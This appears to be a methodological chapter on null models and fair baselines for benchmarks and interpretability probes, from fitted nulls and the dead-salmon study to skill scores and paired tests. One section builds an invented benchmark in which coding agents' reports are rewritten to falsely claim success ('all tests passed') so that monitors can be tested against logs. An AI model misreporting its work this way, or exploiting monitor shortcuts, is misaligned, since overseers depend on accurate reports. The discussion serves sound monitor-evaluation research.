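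Restricting how labels are shuffled can preserve a shortcut in the null model. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) covers medical data with several recordings of each person. If some of a person's recordings are in the training set and others are in the test set, a classifier can score well by recognizing the person instead of the disease. The remedy is to shuffle the diagnoses between people while giving all of one person's recordings the same diagnosis. Recognizing people still raises the score under this null, so a classifier that beats it must have learned something about the disease.

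### Training a null model on the test set

A fitted null can find regularities that nobody thought to write down. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) recommends fitting one to the benchmark itself before release. The designer splits the test questions into, say, five folds, trains a model on four of them with the key input removed, and has it answer the questions in the fifth. Repeating this with a new model for each fold gives every question an answer from a model that did not train on it. Using the test set reveals quirks that separate training data might not share, and many benchmarks have no training data.

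Brown and colleagues tried this on benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos. Their null was Qwen2-7B, a language model that received only the questions and answer options. The table gives its scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
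| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Training raised the null's score most on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use questions built from templates. MMStar uses questions chosen to require the image. Without training, the null scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench. After training, it scored 29.5 and 39.1, a difference that a test with only an untrained model would not have shown.

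On MMMU, which tests academic knowledge, training did not help. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge. A designer therefore needs to test both a fitted null and a strong model that wasn't trained on the benchmark, because either test can miss what the other finds.

VSI-Bench's object-size questions show what a fitted null model can learn. The answer to each question is the longest dimension of an object in a video, in centimeters, and close estimates get partial credit. An earlier baseline that used answer frequencies scored 29.9%. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the object's category and on statistics about that category from the other folds. It scored 61.4% without using the video.

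Nearly all of the forest's predictive power came from the average size of each category. The dishwashers in the benchmark averaged 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so 90 cm is a good answer for any of them. Ceiling lights averaged 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so a model has to look at the particular light to estimate its size. Designers can remove the questions about categories like dishwashers, or choose objects so that sizes vary more within each category. Removal is probably the only option for dishwashers, since real ones hardly vary in size.

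Brown and colleagues also tested removal on the whole benchmark. Hand-written filters took out 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, targeting those that answer statistics made easy. The table shows the effect on a video model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions:

| | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

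Removing the same number of questions at random left the average gap at 12.4, so the wider gap came from which questions the filters removed. But the filters also changed what the benchmark measures, because they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate benchmark.

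If questions about one room are spread over several folds, a fitted null can use answers about that room from its training data. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8. The answer can also leak into the null's inputs through a statistic computed with the gold label of the question being tested. The designer can check for this by shuffling the held-out fold's gold labels and confirming that the null's inputs don't change.

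The results also depend on the type of null, so no single fitted null gives a definitive list of bad questions. When the language model and the forest each selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal, only about 19 were on both lists.

A fitted null trains on gold labels that the tested models never receive, which gives it an unfair advantage over models with no training on similar questions. But developers often train on data that resemble a benchmark, and such data can contain the same regularities. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model on 10,000 questions made from other scenes with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the improvement was available without the video.

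### The dead salmon

A famous null model in brain imaging was a fish. A functional MRI scanner records a signal related to blood oxygen in each of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers then test whether each voxel's signal differs between two conditions, such as looking at pictures and resting. With thousands of tests, some voxels will pass by chance.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 responded significantly to the photographs at p < 0.001, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance. The signals of neighboring voxels are correlated, so false positives tend to come in clusters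 that look like active brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at much looser thresholds.

The correction was already standard in the software, but Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had left it out.

The salmon study shows that analyzing brain scans without correcting for multiple comparisons is faulty, and that the corrected analysis passes the test. People often cite it instead as proof that brain imaging is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, attribute this misreading to the study's only brain image, which shows the voxels before the correction and not the empty result after it. They scanned a second dead salmon and again found false positives before the correction and none after.

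*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis, which researchers infer from limited data and have to test against a stated alternative. For a probe, the test works like this:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its score.
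2. Randomize the network B times, and train and score a new probe each time. These scores form the null distribution.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can be enough for a conventional test.

The paper reports this test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks. Probes for film review sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the null. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since random networks preserve much of it too.

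The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null kept the model's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that. If the researchers had randomized the word vectors too, the trained layers would have received credit for geographic information that was already in their input.

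The paper lists other ways to build a null, such as randomizing one block of layers, using a partly trained network, or randomly rotating the activations. A random rotation would be useless as a null for a linear probe, because it preserves everything the probe can read. But it mixes individual neurons together, so it is suitable for testing the claim that a single neuron represents a concept.

Beating a random network is a weak test of an explanation, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations can all pass it. In the paper's example, a tiny network has two components, A and B, that each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both predict the network's behavior perfectly, so comparing them with random networks can't show which is right. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as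 setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, which refutes the claim that only B matters, and the same intervention on B refutes the other claim.

The paper argues that many recent improvements in interpretability, such as probes of limited capacity and random baselines, are already statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to the possible objection that interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This seems reasonable, provided that researchers test exploratory findings before anyone relies on them.

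### Baselines written by a language model

Strong comparisons take time to build, and reviewers rarely have the means to build their own. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, gave the job to a language model, Claude Opus 5. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had proposed a new deep-learning method. The model wrote a program for each task, which had 30 minutes to run, without internet access, a graphics processor or pretrained models. Ellington and colleagues then measured how much of the deep model's gain the program recovered:

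simple baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a constant answer or a fixed rule. On this skill scale, 0 is the trivial score and 1 is the published model's score rather than a perfect score. The choice of zero matters a lot on some tasks. In one task, predicting how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's answers had a correlation of 0.862 with the truth, compared with 0.973 for the deep model, a gain of only 0.111.

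The programs recovered a median of 95.5% of the gain and a mean of 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, they matched or beat the published model. Of 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% without changing the median.

The automatic baselines are simple competitors rather than null models, because they use the same inputs as the deep models. Some were not especially simple, though, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library. For most tasks the language model could also read the published score in the documentation, which gave it a target.

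It probably did not rely mainly on its memory of the studies. In a further experiment on nine tasks, the median strength was 0.83 with the study's abstract and all the data, but fell to 0.17 with the abstract and the test inputs but no training data.

The same approach could produce fitted nulls if the language model were given a benchmark's items without the key input. Ellington and colleagues did not try this.

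### A monitor that marks the suspicious sentence

An invented benchmark shows how the steps fit together. A company wants to test monitors for its coding agents. After each job, an agent writes a ten-sentence report, and a log records what the agent did. The designers collect 400 honest reports with their logs. In each report, a language model rewrites one sentence so that it contradicts the log, for instance by changing "three tests failed" to "all tests passed". The monitor reads the report and the log and marks the suspicious sentence. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the company's monitor is right 62%.

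The ability claimed is checking a report against a log. The designers list three other sources of points. Reports usually end with results, which are the easiest claims to falsify, so the false sentences tend to come late. The language model adds detail when it rewrites, so they also tend to be long. And they sound more confident than the rest of the report. The designers build a null for each of the first two regularities and a fitted null for the wording and anything they have missed:

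| Null model | Accuracy | Change to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the last sentence | 28% | Choose at random which sentence to falsify |
| Mark the longest sentence | 35% | Have the language model rewrite all ten sentences to similar lengths |
| Language model trained on the reports without the logs, in five folds | 55% | Pair each report with four logs, each contradicting a different sentence |

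The monitor scores 52 points above guessing but only 7 above the fitted null. The monitor may well be checking the logs, but the null achieves most of the same score without them.

The change in the bottom row is the most thorough. The designers leave the report as the agent wrote it and make four altered copies of the log. A predictor that ignores the log will mark the same sentence all four times, so it can be right at most once, or 25% of the time. The change in the middle row is then unnecessary because no sentence is rewritten. Choosing the sentences at random still helps because it limits the last-sentence rule to 10% accuracy on average. All four copies of a report have to go in the same fold. Otherwise the fitted null could learn the answers for three copies and rule out those sentences in the fourth.

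The new design could also create a shortcut that none of the three nulls would detect. Suppose the altered line in each log lacks a time stamp. A program could find that line and mark the report sentence that shares the most words with it, without checking whether the two disagree. This shortcut is the real-world counterpart of Feng and colleagues' code letters because it needs both the report and the log. The designers can guard against it by altering several lines in every log in the same way, so that only one of the changes contradicts the report. They should then run the nulls again, including one that looks for altered lines, because each repair can introduce a new regularity.

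## How to score against a null model, and what the result proves

Researchers can report a method's advantage over a benchmark's null model as lift, as a skill score, or in bits. The choice matters most when the null model scores very high or very low.

### Lift, skill and bits

These are the lifts and skill scores for three pairs of accuracies:

| Null | Method | Lift | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
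| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Lift measures the extra correct answers a user gains from the method. It can mislead in comparisons between benchmarks, because no method can gain more than 0.12 over a null that scores 0.88. Skill scores adjust for this limit but become unstable as the null's score approaches 1. On a 100-item benchmark with a null at 0.96, each additional correct answer adds 0.25 to the skill score. One extra correct answer, which could easily be luck, then earns almost the same skill score as improving on the null from 5 correct answers to 30 on another 100-item benchmark.

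Naagarajan and Streif limit the problem by never dividing the lift by less than 0.10. This raised their worst skill score from −23.3 to −8.5 and did not change the ranking of their 30 method-baseline pairs.

Skill scores can also be biased on small samples. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) shows this for two equally good forecasters. The skill score here is 1 minus the ratio of one forecaster's average squared error to the reference forecaster's, so it should be 0. Its expected value over N forecasts is instead −2/(N − 2), or −0.25 for 10 forecasts, because the ratio becomes very large when the reference forecaster's error happens to be small. The difference between the two errors is not biased in this way.

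Wheatcroft also objects that skill scores measure progress toward a perfect score, which is often out of reach. An experiment by Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how this can mislead. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies. The right weight for each study depends partly on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the networks had to infer. A probe then predicted the total weight from a network's activations, first on ordinary data and then on data where measurement noise hid most of that variation. The floor is the best prediction from the studies' stated precision alone, and the ceiling is the best prediction from everything the network received:

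| Share of variance explained | Ordinary data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe's lift over the floor | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Skill score, with 1 as the top | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Skill score, with the ceiling as the top | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The lift and the ordinary skill score both fell by about half because the data had become less informative. The activations still held about the same share of what could be inferred from the data. Outside such artificial tasks, researchers have to estimate this ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the method look better than it is.

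Bits gained compare the probabilities that a method and a null give to the correct answers, so they can differ even when accuracy is the same. Suppose 10 of 100 agent runs fail, and a null gives every run a 10% chance of failure. A monitor gives 20 runs a 45% chance, and 9 of them fail. It gives the other 80 a 1.25% chance, and 1 fails. Neither gives any run more than a 50% chance of failure, so both have an accuracy of 90% if the benchmark turns the probabilities into yes-or-no answers at that threshold. The monitor's lift is 0, but it gains 0.19 bits per run, and someone who reviewed the 20 runs it rated most likely to fail would find 9 of the 10 failures. Bits gained can also understate how well a method ranks items if its probabilities are badly calibrated, as happened with DeepGaze I.

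### Choosing a fair null

A weak null makes a method look better than it is. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best forecast is each island's usual range of temperatures. Suppose temperatures rise above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% of days on the cold one. A forecaster who forecasts each island's percentage every day knows nothing about any particular day, but has a skill score of about 0.46 against a null that pools the islands and always forecasts 50%.

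Agent benchmarks can have the same fault. If runs on one task fail much more often than runs on another, a monitor that only recognizes the task will beat a null based on the overall failure rate. Fitting and scoring the null separately for each setting fixes this, and would give the island forecaster a skill score of 0.

The strongest null also depends on the score. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that in yes-or-no tasks, under mild conditions, no rule that ignores the input does better on average than answering "yes" for a random subset of the items, with the size of the subset chosen to suit the score. For accuracy on Finley's tornadoes, the best size is zero, so the null always forecasts "no tornado". For F1, which combines precision and recall, the best null always forecasts a tornado. It scores 0.04 against Finley's 0.37, so he easily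 beats the best null on F1, although he loses to the best null on accuracy. The proof doesn't cover nulls that use an item's length or position.

Researchers can also make a null too strong by trying many on the test data and reporting the best. Naagarajan and Streif prevent this by choosing the null on one half of the data and scoring it on the other, which also shows when a complicated null has learned noise. They built a table that lists, for each run length, the step annotators most often labeled as decisive. On held-out runs from the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, the table scored 20.0%, while always naming the second step scored 26.0%. The table probably did worse because there were too few runs of each length to learn from.

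The method needs the same treatment. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, tested six language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 prompts and keeping the best result. They argue that a fair null for the best of t prompts is the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the chance that one guesser gets at most k of n items right, then:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

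The sum runs over every k from 0 to n. On 100 yes-or-no items, the best of 10 guessers averages 57.5%. On 1,000 items, reaching that average would take more than 10,000 guessers. Of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 did not beat this stronger null. This null may be slightly too strict, because a model tends to give similar answers to different prompts and so has fewer chances of a lucky score than independent guessers do.

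### Testing the difference

In the invented benchmark for coding agents, the company's monitor marked the false sentence in 62% of 400 reports, and a null that never saw the logs did so in 55%. The table shows two ways this could have happened:

| Reports | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and null both right | 214 | 114 |
| Only the monitor right | 34 | 134 |
| Only the null right | 6 | 106 |
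| Both wrong | 146 | 46 |

The lift is 0.07 in both cases. A paired test uses only the reports on which either the monitor or the null model was right, but not both, since these would split about evenly if neither were better. Monitor A was right on 34 of its 40 such reports (p < 0.001), and the 95% interval for its lift runs from 0.04 to 0.10. Monitor B was right on 134 of 240 (p = 0.08), and its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15. Comparing accuracies without pairing the reports would hide this difference between the monitors. When several items come from the same source, such as four logs for one report, researchers should resample them as a group, or the interval will be too narrow.

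Testing many methods produces some wins by luck. If 30 methods are no better than their nulls, and each has a 5% chance of appearing better, we should expect 1.5 false wins. Naagarajan and Streif corrected for this in two ways. They used Holm's method for three tests planned in advance, which limits the chance of even one false win. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. For their 30 pairs of methods and baselines, they limited the expected share of wins that were false to 5%. This less strict rule suits a broad survey, where one mistake does little harm.

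### Accuracy on the null's errors

Monitor A's lift is more reliable, but monitor B provides far more information that the null lacks. On the 180 reports the null got wrong, A is right 19% of the time and B 74%, compared with about 10% for a random guess. Someone who always knew whether to trust the null or the monitor could reach 63.5% accuracy with A and 88.5% with B. Combining B with the null therefore offers more to gain, although a real combination would be less accurate than this.

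A method can be useful in this way even if it scores below the null overall. AIM predicted gaze worse than a central blob, but the two combined did better than either alone. Researchers should report accuracy both on the cases the null gets wrong and on the cases it gets right, because on a yes-or-no task, a method that always contradicts the null is right on all of the null's errors and wrong on everything else.

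*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to probes. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a null model given only the word predicts part of speech well. A probe on activations that held information only about the exceptions would score worse than this null, even though the activations would contain exactly the information the null lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the null's inputs and another on those inputs plus the activations, and report the difference in bits.

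Adding each layer to the null's inputs, instead of scoring the two separately, changed the conclusions about where two language models keep grammatical information. When scored separately, ELMo's first layer gained 0.20 bits on parts of speech and its second gained 0.16. When each layer was added to the null's inputs, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In the upper layers of RoBERTa, a later model, the apparent loss of information about parts of speech was mostly a loss of information that the word itself already provided.

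### What a tie with the null shows

People often reason from a tie like this:

1. The null lacks the ability under test.
2. The method scores no higher than the null.
3. So the method gets its points in the same way as the null.
4. So the method has learned nothing.

The null model may have some of the ability being tested. A soft-frozen sparse autoencoder, for instance, can still learn a great deal. The tie may also be uncertain, since a small benchmark often can't rule out a real advantage of several points.

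A method that exactly ties a true null may still get its points differently. A null shows that a shortcut is available but not that a particular model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on SNLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On that dataset, a model that read only the hypothesis scored 70%, and one that read both the premise and the hypothesis scored 91%. They chose items likely to contain a shortcut and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the label is "contradiction". The new premise puts her in the Sahara, which changes the label to "entailment".

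A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and been wrong every time. The model that read both sentences was right on 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items on average. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and highest, at 90%, when it changed from contradiction to entailment. The model clearly used the premise. The drop from 91% suggests that the shortcuts sometimes misled it, though the edited items may also have been harder.

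The paper's title is too strong as a general claim. In a larger test on ten datasets, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*) replaced one part of each input with the same part of another item chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test on which models also score well from part of the input, the rate was about 98% or higher. We therefore can't infer how much a model relies on a shortcut from how strong the shortcut is in the data.

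Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in how much they use the premise. Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised one model's rate on the MNLI swap test from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The swap test is incomplete, because a model can pass it by checking whether the two sentences share words.

The last step of the argument can also fail because researchers tested for the wrong property. Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained to read each square as black, white or empty scored only 74%. In Othello, placing a disc can change the color of the opponent's discs. Garg built a null that uses who placed each disc but ignores later color changes, and it was right about 80% of the squares.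 That comparison alone would suggest that the network doesn't keep track of the board in a form that a linear probe can read. But when other researchers trained a linear probe to read each square as "mine", "theirs" or empty, it scored 99%, against 81% for the matching null.

If the method ties with the null model, this benchmark can't distinguish the method from a predictor without the ability. Any claim that the method has or lacks the ability needs other evidence.

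### When a correction removes real knowledge

A null model can score well by using patterns that a useful system should also use. For example, people tend to look at the center of pictures, and shuffled AUC goes too far by penalizing gaze models that include this tendency. Subtracting such a prior is right when measuring what a method adds to it, but a monitor in use should keep the prior.

Suppose a warning sign is ten times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. If 20% of runs fail, a run with the sign has a 71% chance of being a failure. If 1% fail, the chance is 9%. A monitor that ignored the failure rate would give both runs the same score, and one that learned the 20% rate would badly overestimate the risk where only 1% of runs fail. If the monitor's designers keep the prior failure rate separate from the evidence, operators can replace it when the setting changes, provided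 that the sign is equally informative in both settings.

Some priors change direction between settings. In the τ-bench runs, failed runs tended to be longer on the airline task but slightly shorter on the retail task. A monitor that learned from the airline data to treat long runs as likely failures would do slightly worse than chance on retail.

Statistical adjustment can also remove real evidence. If stuck agents keep trying and produce long runs, the length is a consequence of the failure. Naagarajan and Streif's detector had a lower AUC after they removed the effect of length, but this lower AUC may understate the detector's value to an operator.

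Discouraging a shortcut can also lower a model's ordinary accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the examples in GPT-3's prompt, the model changed its answer on 77% of swapped test items, up from 66%, but its ordinary accuracy on MNLI fell from 77% to 66%. Adding ordinary neutral examples did not lower accuracy, so the larger share of neutral examples doesn't explain the fall. The correction would be worth the lost accuracy only if the model had to work on data where the shortcut fails.

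### Predicting well and explaining how

Whether to subtract the prior depends on the claim that the score is meant to support:

| | "The method predicts well" | "The method works in this way" |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Performance with the prior included, at the failure rate and alarm threshold expected in use | Gain over the null, in accuracy or bits |
| Comparison | Null and best simple competitor, in each setting | Several nulls, stated in advance |
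| Further evidence | New data from the place where people will use it | Accuracy on the null's errors, gain from combining the two, and an intervention on the supposed mechanism |

Garg recommends choosing the null before looking at the method's scores. If no single null is clearly right, researchers can report a series in which each null gets all the inputs of the one before it plus at least one more. Readers can then see which input makes the method's advantage disappear. Even a large gain over every null shows only that the activations contain some information, so researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses it.

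Garg reanalyzed a set of published probes that predicted a chat user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama-2's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only short fragments of the conversation's text reached 92% to 98%. For someone who only wants to predict these attributes, the text classifier is simpler and about as good. The similar accuracy doesn't establish whether the model represents its users, because the conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attributes.

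Testing that claim would require conversations whose wording reveals less about the correct label. Training and testing on different topics can make wording less useful, as results from other probes, which detect whether a statement is true, show. A text classifier using only the wording scored 97% to 99% within two sets of statements comparing numbers. When Garg trained it on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it scored 49%, which is chance. The published probes scored 97% when tested the same way.
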